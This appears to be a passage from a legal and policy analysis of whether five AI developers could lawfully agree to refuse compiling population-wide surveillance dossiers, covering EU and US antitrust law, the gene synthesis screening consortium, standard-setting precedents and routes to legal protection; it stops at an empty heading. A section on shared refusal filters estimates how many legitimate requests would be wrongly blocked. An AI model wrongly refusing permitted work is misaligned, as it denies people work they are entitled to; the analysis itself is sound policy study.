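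This test is narrower than the one in the washing-machine decision, under which benefits to society would have been enough even if individual buyers gained nothing. The guidelines approve the agreement in an updated washing-machine example, but on the grounds that buyers save money and make up most of the population. Colangelo (2024) concluded that the Commission had cautiously confirmed its traditional position while considering broader kinds of benefit.

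The guidelines also count the satisfaction customers get from buying a product that does less harm to others. If the developers' other customers would together pay 70 more for AI services from companies that refuse dossiers, their benefit would exceed the buyer's loss of 60. The Commission accepts surveys as evidence but warns that what people say they prefer can differ from what they buy. The developers would still need the broader market definition, because those customers don't buy dossiers.

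Leakage makes the fair-share condition harder to meet. Let *q* again be the probability that an outsider does the job, now for 130. The dossier customer then loses only 30, but the other customers lose the protection. On the broad market definition, and with a quarter of the harm falling on other customers, the refusal benefits customers overall only if

100(1 − *q*) > 60(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or *q* < 0.57.

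The guidelines make the same point about washing machines. If only two of ten makers drop their polluting models, buyers can switch to the other eight, and pollution barely falls. In the US, developers can point to a willing outsider as evidence that their agreement does little harm to competition. In Europe, the same outsider also weakens their claim that the agreement produced a benefit.

When the work is lawful, the developers have a good argument that their agreement is indispensable. Given the payoffs, each would take the job if acting alone, and the guidelines accept that competition sometimes fails to prevent harm to third parties. The developers must still explain why a label would not be enough. The reason is presumably that any of them could drop the label and take the fee.

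The argument that an agreement is indispensable is much weaker where the law already forbids the work that developers would refuse, because the Commission reasons that each company must then obey the law on its own. EU data protection law probably forbids many private customers from ordering dossiers on the whole European population. An agreement may still be indispensable if it achieves the legal goal faster or goes substantially beyond the law, for example by including dossiers that the law does not cover.

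An agreement that covers an entire industry can still leave enough competition. Under the guidelines, companies may stop using a polluting technology if they continue to compete on price or quality. The five developers would still compete for everything except dossiers. Under the narrow market definition, however, they would have eliminated all competition in the market.

The refusal therefore probably fails the exemption test if dossiers are a separate market. It has a reasonable chance of passing if the market is broad, the evidence of customers' preferences is good and there is little leakage. A rule against work that harms the developers' own customers would be easier to defend.

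### What European officials have said about AI safety agreements

The Commission's chapter on sustainability does not settle how the Commission would treat AI developers. When Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver in September 2026, Constantin observed that nobody had asked the EU for one and that the EU had none to grant. The Commission does offer informal guidance on novel or unresolved questions, and its guidelines specifically invite such questions about sustainability agreements. The developers could ask whether an agreement to refuse to violate people's privacy qualifies as one. A favorable letter would be useful but would not give them an exemption.

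Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief suggested competition makes AI safer and also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In the same report, a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

The European remark is discouraging for developers that want to argue that competition drives them to accept harmful work. It is consistent with the guidelines, under which governments should deal with harm to third parties mainly through regulation, with agreements between companies as a second choice. But an enforcer who believes that competition generally reduces risk can still accept an exception for a job like the dossiers.

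### When the US and European answers differ

A developer that sells in the US, the EU and Britain must satisfy all three legal systems. An agreement that qualifies for exemption under Article 101(3) can still violate Section 1, and a US decision not to sue does not bind the Commission or the CMA. Each clause of a single worldwide standard must therefore pass the strictest test that applies to it. The developers might justify a clause in Europe by its benefits to customers who value privacy, but a US court might ignore those benefits.

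The developers face a more awkward conflict over evidence. To show that their agreement is indispensable under European law, they would write that none of them could afford to refuse the dossiers alone. In the US, a plaintiff could quote that statement as evidence of a conspiracy, or compare it to the engineers' failed safety defense. That comparison would hurt even developers that openly admitted their agreement.

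Developers can reduce this conflict by relying on the same facts in both places, especially evidence that refusing to compile dossiers keeps other customers willing to buy AI. That evidence supports the claim that customers receive a fair share of the agreement's benefits in Europe, and the claim that the agreement increases output in the US.

If the standard would be legal in Europe but not in the US, the developers could limit it to European customers and work. US antitrust law generally does not apply to agreements that affect only foreign markets. Each developer would then have to decide alone what to refuse in the US. If all five immediately refused the same work there, a plaintiff would argue that the European agreement was a cover for a worldwide one.

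A territorial limit is easier to apply through contracts than through training. A developer can give its European customers different terms, but a model trained to refuse requests for dossiers will refuse them everywhere unless the developer maintains separate versions. Developers that want different rules in different places would do better to agree on terms of service and leave each company to decide how to train its models.

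A government can remove antitrust liability in its own territory by requiring developers to refuse. Under the 2023 guidelines, companies are not liable if public authorities compelled them to make the agreement, but encouragement is not enough. A European requirement would not by itself excuse the same agreement in the US, where the developers would need protection under US law.

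## Setting up the standard: drafting, membership, checking and penalties

A careful procedure cannot make an unlawful refusal lawful, but it affects the evidence a court will see if the dossier customer sues. The US Supreme Court has been more lenient towards private safety standards when the process kept members' commercial interests out, and the European Commission's soft safe harbor requires a transparent procedure that competitors can join. Many precautions that lower antitrust risk also make a standard slower to adopt or easier to evade.

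### How gene synthesis companies refuse orders together

Companies that make DNA to order already screen orders and refuse some under a common rule. Their customers are mostly researchers developing medicines or crops, but someone could use the service to build a dangerous pathogen. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a reporter for The Guardian drew attention to the problem in 2006 by having a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment. Three years later the five largest suppliers, with 80% of the market, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009).

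Members follow a common protocol. ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes how they compare each gene order with a regulated-pathogen database that the consortium developed. They also check who the customer is. If an order raises concern, the company asks the customer to show a legitimate purpose, then decides for itself whether to fill the order.

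The consortium has grown from 5 members to 36, but Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, still puts its market share at about 80%. The two estimates may define the market differently, but coverage does not seem to have improved much. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite expert estimates that companies still fill about 20% of orders without screening them. Covering 80% of the market stops fewer than 80% of dangerous customers, because a determined one can look for a company that doesn't screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) warns that partial adoption sends risky orders to the least regulated suppliers, which is the same leakage problem the five developers face.

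Enforcement is weak. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that the consortium did not require retesting. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) approached 56 organizations and interviewed 18, nearly all of them connected with the consortium. Only seven said they evaluated their own screening regularly or at random, and the organizations that agreed to talk were probably more careful than the rest. Companies that screen also risk losing customers who want faster delivery and fewer questions, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025).

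In November 2026 the US government announced that recipients of federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test suppliers instead of accepting their word. Recipients that break the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening.

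No one appears to have brought an antitrust suit against the consortium. A customer who sued would have to explain in court why it wanted the refused DNA, and the law already controls many of the most dangerous sequences. The protocol also lets legitimate laboratories buy what they need, while a rule against population-wide dossiers would turn away nearly every buyer. The consortium is therefore a better guide to running a refusal standard than to whether a court would uphold one.

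### Eight steps

The five developers could set up their standard in the following order.

| Step | What lowers antitrust risk | What it costs in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a host | Independent staff interpret the rule | They know less about the models and work more slowly |
| 2. Open the membership | Any developer can join on the same terms | Companies that want a weak rule can join too |
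| 3. Define the task | The rule names measurable acts, not customers or prices | Customers can stay just below the threshold |
| 4. Consult | Buyers and outsiders can object before the vote | Buyers can place their orders before the rule starts |
| 5. Publish | Everyone can see the terms and the reasons | Evaders learn where the limit is |
| 6. Allow stricter policies and exit | Each developer keeps control of its business | A developer can leave to take a large job |
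| 7. Test compliance | An outsider checks, and rivals see no secrets | Some contracts will escape the check |
| 8. Review | The rule lapses if members can't still justify it | Opponents get another chance to weaken it |

### Choosing a host

The host organizes the drafting and answers questions about what the rule means. Answering those questions can be legally risky, as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows. The Society published safety codes for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, until Hydrolevel won an important customer with a device that worked after a short delay.

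A McDonnell & Miller vice president sat on the Society's boiler subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a letter asking the Society about such delays, and the chairman then drafted the Society's answer. The answer, sent on official letterhead, implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the Society liable even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority.

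The host of a refusal standard faces the same danger if an employee of one developer can rule that a rival's new search tool produces "dossiers". The host's own staff should make these rulings, publish their reasons and let the affected company appeal. They will need more time than the developers' engineers would, and they may understand the product less well.

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate to host the standard. All six of its members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, such as those related to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, according to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Felstead found very few public details about how the information sharing works.

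The forum has been cautious about antitrust law even when its members face a shared threat. Meserole, its executive director, said that members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" just to discuss how to identify distillation of their models. They had not discussed how to counter it, Just Security reports. Without clearer legal advice, members that have not discussed a joint response to companies copying their models are unlikely to draft a joint refusal to serve paying customers. In his written testimony, Meserole asked the government for guidance on what security information companies may share.

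The forum has two other drawbacks as a host. Its members fund it, so a court might doubt its independence, and its policy against lobbying would keep it from asking Congress to ban the dossiers outright. An established standards body would look more neutral. Meserole's testimony cites a project at INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, to write a framework for managing risks from the most advanced AI. Such bodies usually have rules on balanced committees and appeals, and a federal statute gives some of them partial antitrust protection. But they are used to describing good practice and have less experience punishing companies that ignore it.

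### Opening the membership without losing the vote

The developers should admit any company that can do the refused work and agrees to the terms. Open membership helps rebut the claim that five large companies have formed a private club, and it reduces leakage. But it also lets a company join to sabotage the rule.

This kind of sabotage led to *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), in which the Supreme Court accepted that product standards can be valuable. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head wanted the code to approve its plastic pipes for electrical wiring, and a panel of the association supported the proposal. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. Allied Tube alone recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife.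 Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote.

The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, it would have passed by 390 to 164, assuming they all voted against it. Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, and it argued that it had been lobbying the governments that adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because the people who set the standard had financial reasons to restrain competition and no official authority.

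The dossier standard could give each organization one vote and divide a committee of twelve equally among developers, customers and independent experts. A rule would need three of the four votes in each group. No company could then gain votes by enrolling its staff, and the developers could not outvote the other two groups. But any two customers could block a rule, and the customers who care most about dossiers may be those who want to buy them.

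The host should also watch for voting rules that favor large companies. Berman reports that the gene synthesis consortium requires companies to have $5 million in revenue to vote. Such a threshold keeps tiny companies from outvoting the others, but a small AI developer could fairly complain about having to obey a rule it could not vote on.

### Defining the task

A usable rule might bar signatories from linking records from two or more sources to show the movements, web browsing or associations of more than 10,000 identifiable people. An outsider could check each part. The rule would apply whoever the buyer is, and it would leave developers free to analyze anonymous records or answer a question about one person. By contrast, a vague ban on "abusive surveillance" could let the host favor some companies over others.

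Because the wording is precise, it forbids a public health agency from tracing 12,000 contacts in an epidemic but allows a stalker's employer to profile 9,000 people. The committee could add exceptions for court orders and emergencies, and publish worked examples of requests the standard forbids and allows. It should not try to solve the problem by listing trustworthy customers.

Gene synthesis companies check customers closely, but each can use its own records. The five developers could also check customers separately. If they circulated the names of customers they had refused, the list would resemble the red cards that the dress manufacturers used against uncooperative shops.

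### Consulting and publishing

The drafters should consult small developers, privacy groups, likely buyers of dossiers, and organizations that search for missing people. For example, a group of German gene synthesis companies held a workshop in April 2008, circulated a draft code that year, and took comments through the first half of 2009, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). Their code relied on experts to review matches, which proved expensive as the price of DNA fell. AI developers should expect a similar problem if their rule requires a person to read every borderline request.

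If the consultation on the dossier rule took a year, the customer could have its dossiers before the rule took effect. Each developer may refuse the job in the meantime for its own reasons, but an understanding that nobody will take it until the vote would already be an agreement. A lawyer should therefore attend the meetings, and nobody should mention current bids, prices or customers.

The host should publish the final rule, the votes, the objections and its answers to those objections. Secrecy would make evasion harder but would also make the standard look like a conspiracy. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule and keep the test questions confidential.

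### Leaving the standard

A signatory must be free to adopt a stricter policy than the standard requires. It should also be free to leave, which helps show that each developer still runs its own business. But a developer could then leave, compile the dossiers the next day and avoid any penalty.

A public notice period would reduce the temptation to leave. Suppose a developer must announce its departure 90 days in advance, and the customer is willing to wait. If no rival follows, the developer takes the whole fee and ends at 75. But after the announcement, each of the others would also do better by leaving than by staying, losing 25 and earning nothing.

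If all four followed and accepted the job, the first to leave would end with a payoff of −5, so a developer that expects this would rather stay and keep its payoff of 0. The notice period doesn't work if the rivals refuse on principle, because the first to leave can then count on having the job to itself. The notice period also creates a legal risk. Each developer may decide for itself how to respond to a departure, but if developers tell one another in advance that they would follow, a plaintiff will call it a threat that holds the conspiracy together.

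### Testing refusals without sharing secrets

An outside tester can do much of its work as an ordinary customer. It opens accounts with all five developers and sends invented requests, some of which the rule forbids and some of which only look similar. The tester doesn't need to see real customers' data, which customers often insist on keeping confidential. Gene synthesis companies, for example, generally promise not to show customers' sequences to third parties, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) reports that some companies consider this promise critical to their business.

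If each result is independent, a model that accepts 5% of forbidden requests has a 36% chance of passing a test of 20 requests, but only a 5% chance of passing a test of 60. To have the same 95% chance of catching a model that accepts 1%, the tester would need about 300 requests.

The tester should tell each developer only its own result. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, which is quicker than using a common tester but shows each company where its rival is weak. A plaintiff could describe a common tester as the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, but that risk is lower if the tester keeps each company's information separate.

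A federal appeals court decision about hotels is somewhat encouraging here. Several hotels used the same pricing software, which combined each hotel's own data with public prices but did not pool their confidential data. The court upheld the dismissal of the antitrust claims, as the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, explained in 2026 comments to the US antitrust agencies.

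ICLE also describes a former US safe harbor for sharing health-care data that is a useful model for publishing the results. An independent party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five organizations had to contribute, none could supply more than 25%, and the published figures had to be aggregated. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, but its conditions are still sensible.

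Five developers would just meet the minimum, and the tester could keep each one's share at 20% by sending them all the same number of requests. If only two developers had signed, each could work out the other's rate from the average. A developer that accepted 2% of forbidden requests and saw a published average of 6% would know that its rival accepted 10%.

The three-month delay would also give developers time to fix weaknesses before customers learned of them. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want DNA screening policies to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The same reasoning applies to dossiers, because naming a developer that fails the test embarrasses the developer but also shows customers where they can get one.

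Test requests won't reveal a private contract under which a developer supplies a special version of its model. To check for one, the tester's staff could read contracts and usage records at the developer's offices, take no copies, and report only whether such a contract exists. Checking a classified contract would require security clearances and probably the customer's permission, which an agency that wanted secret dossiers would be very unlikely to give. The remaining safeguard would then be a statement signed by a senior executive, which an employee might later expose as false.

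Splitting an order among several developers is even harder to detect. To add up each customer's orders, the tester would have to collect information about who buys what from whom, and any warning it gave would reveal some of this to rivals. It is safer for each developer to make customers certify that they are not ordering the other parts elsewhere. Customers can lie, but a developer that discovers the lie can cancel the contract on its own.

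### Penalties for signatories and outsiders

Penalties are safest when rivals do not impose them. If a developer publicly promises not to compile dossiers but secretly does so, the FTC may be able to sue it for deceiving customers. Customers could also write the promise into their contracts with the developer. Both approaches depend on someone discovering the breach and caring enough to act.

The host could also withdraw a label that shows customers who complies, after giving the developer a hearing. The cost to the developer depends on how much customers value the label. Write *L* for the value of the label, *D* for a deposit the developer forfeits, and *p* for the probability that the tester catches a breach. To stop a developer that would gain 75 by taking the job alone, the standard needs

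*p*(*L* + *D*) > 75.

If the label is worth 30 and the tester catches three out of four breaches, the deposit must be above 70. Better testing allows a smaller deposit. If the tester caught every breach, a deposit just above 45 would be enough.

The deposit carries more antitrust risk than the label because it more obviously binds the developers. They can reduce the risk by fixing the amount in advance and letting the tester decide whether a breach has occurred. Forfeited money should go to a charity rather than the other signatories, who would otherwise gain from having a rival found in breach. The dress manufacturers' Guild, which fined members for supplying shops it had blacklisted, is an example to avoid.

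A deposit of 70 is 3.5% of annual revenue for a developer that earns 2,000 and 70% for one that earns 100. A smaller deposit would not deter small developers from cheating, since they would gain the same 75 from the dossiers. They could instead pay an insurer a small premium to guarantee the full deposit, provided the insurer could recover the money from a developer that cheated.

Signatories should not punish outsiders at all. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the manufacturer of a gas burner had twice failed to get the American Gas Association's seal of approval. It claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than some approved ones, and that its competitors had influenced the tests. The association's members included gas utilities, which allegedly refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a valid antitrust claim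 if it could prove these allegations. Without the refusal to supply gas, the lack of a seal might have done the manufacturer little harm, because customers could have ignored it and used the burner anyway.

Signatories should not ask cloud companies to refuse developers without the label, because withholding computing power could have the same effect as withholding the gas. A signatory that also runs a cloud business should decide whom to serve without consulting the other signatories. Signatories must therefore accept that outsiders may take the work they refuse, even if this makes the standard much less useful.

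### Small rivals and useful work

The review should look for damage caused by the standard as well as breaches of it. The developers could set the standard to expire after two years unless the committee renews it, and end it earlier if a law bans the dossiers. Each review would give opponents another chance to weaken the standard, but a standard that nobody reconsiders will eventually block work for reasons that no longer apply.

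The first question is how the standard affects small developers. An annual testing cost equal to 0.1% of one developer's revenue would be 10% of the revenue of a developer that earns one-hundredth as much. Warning signs include long waits for approval, tests that only the largest companies' software can pass, and small members leaving.

In gene synthesis, experts disagree about how serious this danger is. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, among the main policy challenges. Hovde and colleagues, who favor mandatory screening, think capture is unlikely because the market is competitive and free screening tools exist. They also found that companies and scientists see uncertainty about what counts as adequate screening as the biggest burden. For AI, this suggests that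 a clear rule and a free set of practice tests could help small developers more than an exemption would. But far fewer companies can build advanced AI models than can make DNA, so the argument about competition is weaker for AI.

Refusing useful work may be a bigger problem. Suppose the developers receive 10,000 requests a year to analyze large collections of records, and 50 of those requests break the rule. A filter that catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 45 dossiers and 199 legitimate projects, so more than four in five of the blocked requests would have complied with the rule.

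If all five developers use the same filter, a legitimate customer wrongly refused by one will be refused by the others too. With five separate filters that make independent mistakes, that customer would almost certainly find a developer willing to help. But someone seeking dossiers could also try all five, and if each filter misses 10% of forbidden requests, the chance that at least one developer accepts is 41%. The developers would therefore have to choose between fewer wrongful refusals and fewer dossiers. Real filters probably make similar mistakes, which would narrow the difference between shared and separate filters.

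Separate filters are safer under antitrust law because each developer still decides how to apply the rule. If the developers choose a common filter, they should at least let a wrongly blocked customer appeal quickly to a person. The tester's harmless lookalike requests would show how often the filter blocks customers wrongly. Hovde and colleagues report that scientists often don't know which DNA orders a supplier will flag or what documents will satisfy it, so the developers should publish which requests they flag and what documents they accept.

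### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A standard can also make companies less careful. Suppose one developer starts refusing to profile more than 1,000 people and advertises itself as the best choice for privacy. Its rivals may have to match it or lose customers. They would prefer that everyone agree to stay at 10,000, and regular meetings about the standard would give them a chance to arrange this.

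The US government accused carmakers of something similar in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969). General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors had worked together on pollution controls since the 1950s and shared their patents without charging royalties. The Justice Department alleged that they had agreed not to compete over the technology and to install new devices only on dates they all accepted. According to the complaint, they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. They fitted them to the 1966 models after the state approved devices from independent manufacturers.

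The carmakers settled in October 1969 without admitting they had broken the law. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls. It also limited their exchanges of confidential technical information and their joint statements to regulators. The case shows that a joint project with an admirable purpose can protect its members from having to do better, though it never went to trial and so does not prove that the cooperation slowed progress.

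The European case ended with an admission by Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged estimates of how much fluid the cars would use. A car with a bigger tank can use more fluid and clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, explains that this conduct could limit competition to clean exhaust better than the law required.

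The Commission fined the companies €875,189,000, and all of them acknowledged their part, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Volkswagen was fined €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) reports that the Commission reduced all the fines by 20% because it had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. AI developers could not count on the same discount now that the Commission has treated such collusion as a cartel.

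BMW says that it consistently built bigger tanks than the working groups had agreed and that the Commission recognized this (BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*), but it still had to pay a fine. A developer that joined an agreement not to exceed the minimum could therefore be liable even if it privately did more.

The competition department did not object to several things the carmakers had done together. They had agreed on a standard filler neck that let drivers use any AdBlue bottle, and on quality requirements that each company could exceed. They had also used anonymous, combined data to plan a refill network, and taken a joint position on future laws without using it to coordinate their business. Developers can conclude that a common definition of a dossier is much safer than a common promise about how little each will refuse.

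The host can check whether the minimum has become a maximum by counting how many signatories exceed it. Among the consortium members that Kane and Parker interviewed, six screened only as much as the protocol required and the rest were stricter, so the protocol's minimum had not become a maximum. If all five AI developers stayed at exactly 10,000 profiles year after year, the host should ask why. The number might simply be a good one, but meeting minutes in which one developer complained that another was refusing too much would suggest that developers were pressing one another not to exceed the minimum.

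## Obtaining legal protection from agencies and Congress

The five developers could cut their legal risk much further with government help. An agency could promise not to sue them, Congress could exempt them from antitrust law, or a legislature could forbid the dossiers so that they no longer needed an agreement. Most existing protection covers information sharing or joint research, and very little covers a promise to turn down lawful work.

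### The routes compared

| Route | What it covers | Whom it binds | Speed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Proposed conduct that companies describe to the Justice Department | The department, which can change its mind | Often months | Available |
| FTC advisory opinion | Proposed conduct that raises a new or important question | The FTC, which can withdraw it | Often months | Available |
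| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and production | Courts and all plaintiffs | Notice within 90 days of signing | In force |
| Its 2004 extension | Standards bodies, but not their members | Courts and all plaintiffs | Notice within 90 days of starting work | In force |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Cooperation that the government sponsors for national defense | Courts and all plaintiffs | Months | In force, but needs a government sponsor |
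| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Sharing cyber threat information and defenses | Courts and all plaintiffs | Immediate | Long-term renewal unresolved in June |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Sharing information and agreeing on limits to reduce six AI risks | Courts and all plaintiffs, with exceptions | Immediate after notice | A bill, not yet law |
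| Joint lobbying | Asking for a law, but not refusing work in the meantime | Courts and all plaintiffs | Immediate, though the law may take years | Available |
| Binding mandate | Whatever work the law forbids | Every developer under that law | Usually years | Senate talks stalled in September |

Protection matters a lot to the developers because, with treble damages, a one-in-twelve chance of losing to the customer cancels their gain from refusing. If a statute limited the award to the customer's actual loss of 100, each developer would pay 20 and could tolerate a one-in-four chance of losing.

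### Asking an agency first

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge proposed conduct. The developers would describe their standard in writing before adopting it and supply any documents the department requested. The department could say that it did not currently intend to sue, say that it might, or decline to answer. According to its rules, the department has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared this way when the companies had disclosed everything.

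A favorable letter would not bind state attorneys general or stop the dossier customer from suing for treble damages. The department might also change its view later. In 2015 it told the IEEE, an engineering standards body, that it would not challenge a new patent policy. In 2020, under a different administration, it sent a second letter criticizing how people had interpreted the first.

Just Security objects that business reviews and FTC advisory opinions often take months, which is too slow when researchers find a dangerous flaw in several companies' models. The delay matters less for a refusal standard, since drafting and consultation could take a year anyway. The agencies can also choose to work faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they aimed to answer urgent public health requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

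Approval would be harder to get if the customer for the dossiers were a federal agency, because the developers would be asking the Justice Department to approve a joint refusal to sell to the government it represents. Officials might see the request as a negotiating tactic and would at least ask the agency for its opinion.

The FTC's advisory opinions offer slightly more security. Under its rules, if the FTC withdraws an opinion, it will not pursue a company for what the company did in good faith while relying on that opinion, as long as the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly. But private plaintiffs can still sue.

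General guidance would help developers decide whether to make such a request. In 2000, the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead reports that the agencies considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

The old guidelines would not have protected the five developers much. Their "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market, but a refusal standard needs nearly every capable supplier to work. The guidelines were more useful for explaining, in general terms, when the agencies would weigh an agreement's benefits.

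On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance. In a comment for the Mercatus Center, a former FTC general counsel called the inquiry "timely and welcome". RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among the others that asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have issued a replacement since.

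New guidelines could help a refusal standard by stating that the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a promise not to sell one use of a general-purpose product. The guidelines are more likely to address distillation first. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against it, and few officials would object to protecting American models from foreign copying.

### Statutes that protect some cooperation

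**Joint research.** Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. The law requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus costs and attorney's fees. A defendant can recover its fees if the plaintiff's claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

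The five developers could use this law to build and test a filter that recognizes requests for dossiers. Felstead points out that the law expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it probably would not protect their promise to use the filter to turn customers away. He suggests that Congress could amend the law to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent and time-limited process.

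Felstead's examples of such risks are newly discovered flaws in a model and unexpected dangerous capabilities. A refusal to compile dossiers fits neither, because the developers would refuse even if their models worked perfectly. Just Security adds that the notification process suits formal contracts better than informal cooperation between researchers. This objection doesn't apply to a written refusal standard, which would be a formal agreement.

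The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gave similar protection to organizations that write voluntary standards, if they are open and balanced, work by consensus and allow appeals. The protection covers drafting a standard, interpreting it and checking whether products conform to it. An established body that hosted the refusal standard could therefore limit its damages to the customer's actual loss.

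The developers would not get the same protection. The act excludes the companies that take part in a standards body, and it keeps treble damages for participants that stand to benefit directly from the standard. If the customer lost 100 and proved that both the host and the developers were liable, the host would be liable for 100 and the developers for 300. The act makes it easier to find a host but gives the developers little reason to sign.

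**Voluntary agreements for national defense.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors. A federal agency must find that conditions may directly threaten national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defense against antitrust suits, but they bear the burden of proving it.

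The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic. In 2025 the Energy Department used it to organize companies that supply nuclear fuel. Both agreements were meant to increase supply, but the act does not clearly rule out an agreement to withhold a dangerous service.

An agreement to refuse help with biological weapons could plausibly qualify. An agreement to refuse to supply the dossiers is a much harder case, especially if a federal agency wants them, because another part of the government would have to declare that the refusal serves national defense. The act also gives the sponsor a good deal of control, since officials attend the meetings and help write the terms. Developers that want to limit what the government does with AI may not want it to run their agreement.

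**Cybersecurity.** In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Private companies do not violate antitrust law under the act when they exchange threat information or defenses for cybersecurity purposes.

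The act would let the five developers warn one another about an account that is using their models to break into a hospital. But it does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, so each developer would have to decide for itself whether to close the account. The protection has also become less dependable, because Congress let the act lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it for short periods. In June 2026 a long-term renewal was still held up, partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ArcaMax.

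### Persuading a legislature to forbid the work

Antitrust law already allows developers to lobby together for a ban on population-wide dossiers, as long as they don't jointly refuse to compile them to put pressure on lawmakers. They could build on the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House of Representatives passed in April 2024 but which did not become law. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal records without a court order. A similar ban would remove important customers for dossiers, though private buyers could still order them.

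A law that bound developers directly would do more, because it would apply to outsiders as well as signatories, and developers would not need to prove that they had refused independently. But it would protect only the conduct it required. If the law banned dossiers on more than 50,000 people and developers agreed to stop at 10,000, their agreement could still be challenged.

Congress was not close to passing a general AI safety law in autumn 2026. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, defines acceptable safeguards by weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. A mandate based on that definition would more naturally cover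 help with biological weapons than help with dossiers, which cause gradual harm, mostly to privacy.

A single state could act first, because federal antitrust law generally does not forbid what a state requires. But if the state let the developers decide what counted as a dossier, it would have to actively supervise them to keep them immune. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practicing dentists, had no immunity when it told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because the state had not supervised the decision.

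Official encouragement does not protect companies from antitrust liability the way a law can. On September 29, 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary self-policing accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). A moral obligation is not a defense in an antitrust suit, and under *Socony-Vacuum*, neither is officials' tacit approval.

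### The July 2026 bill

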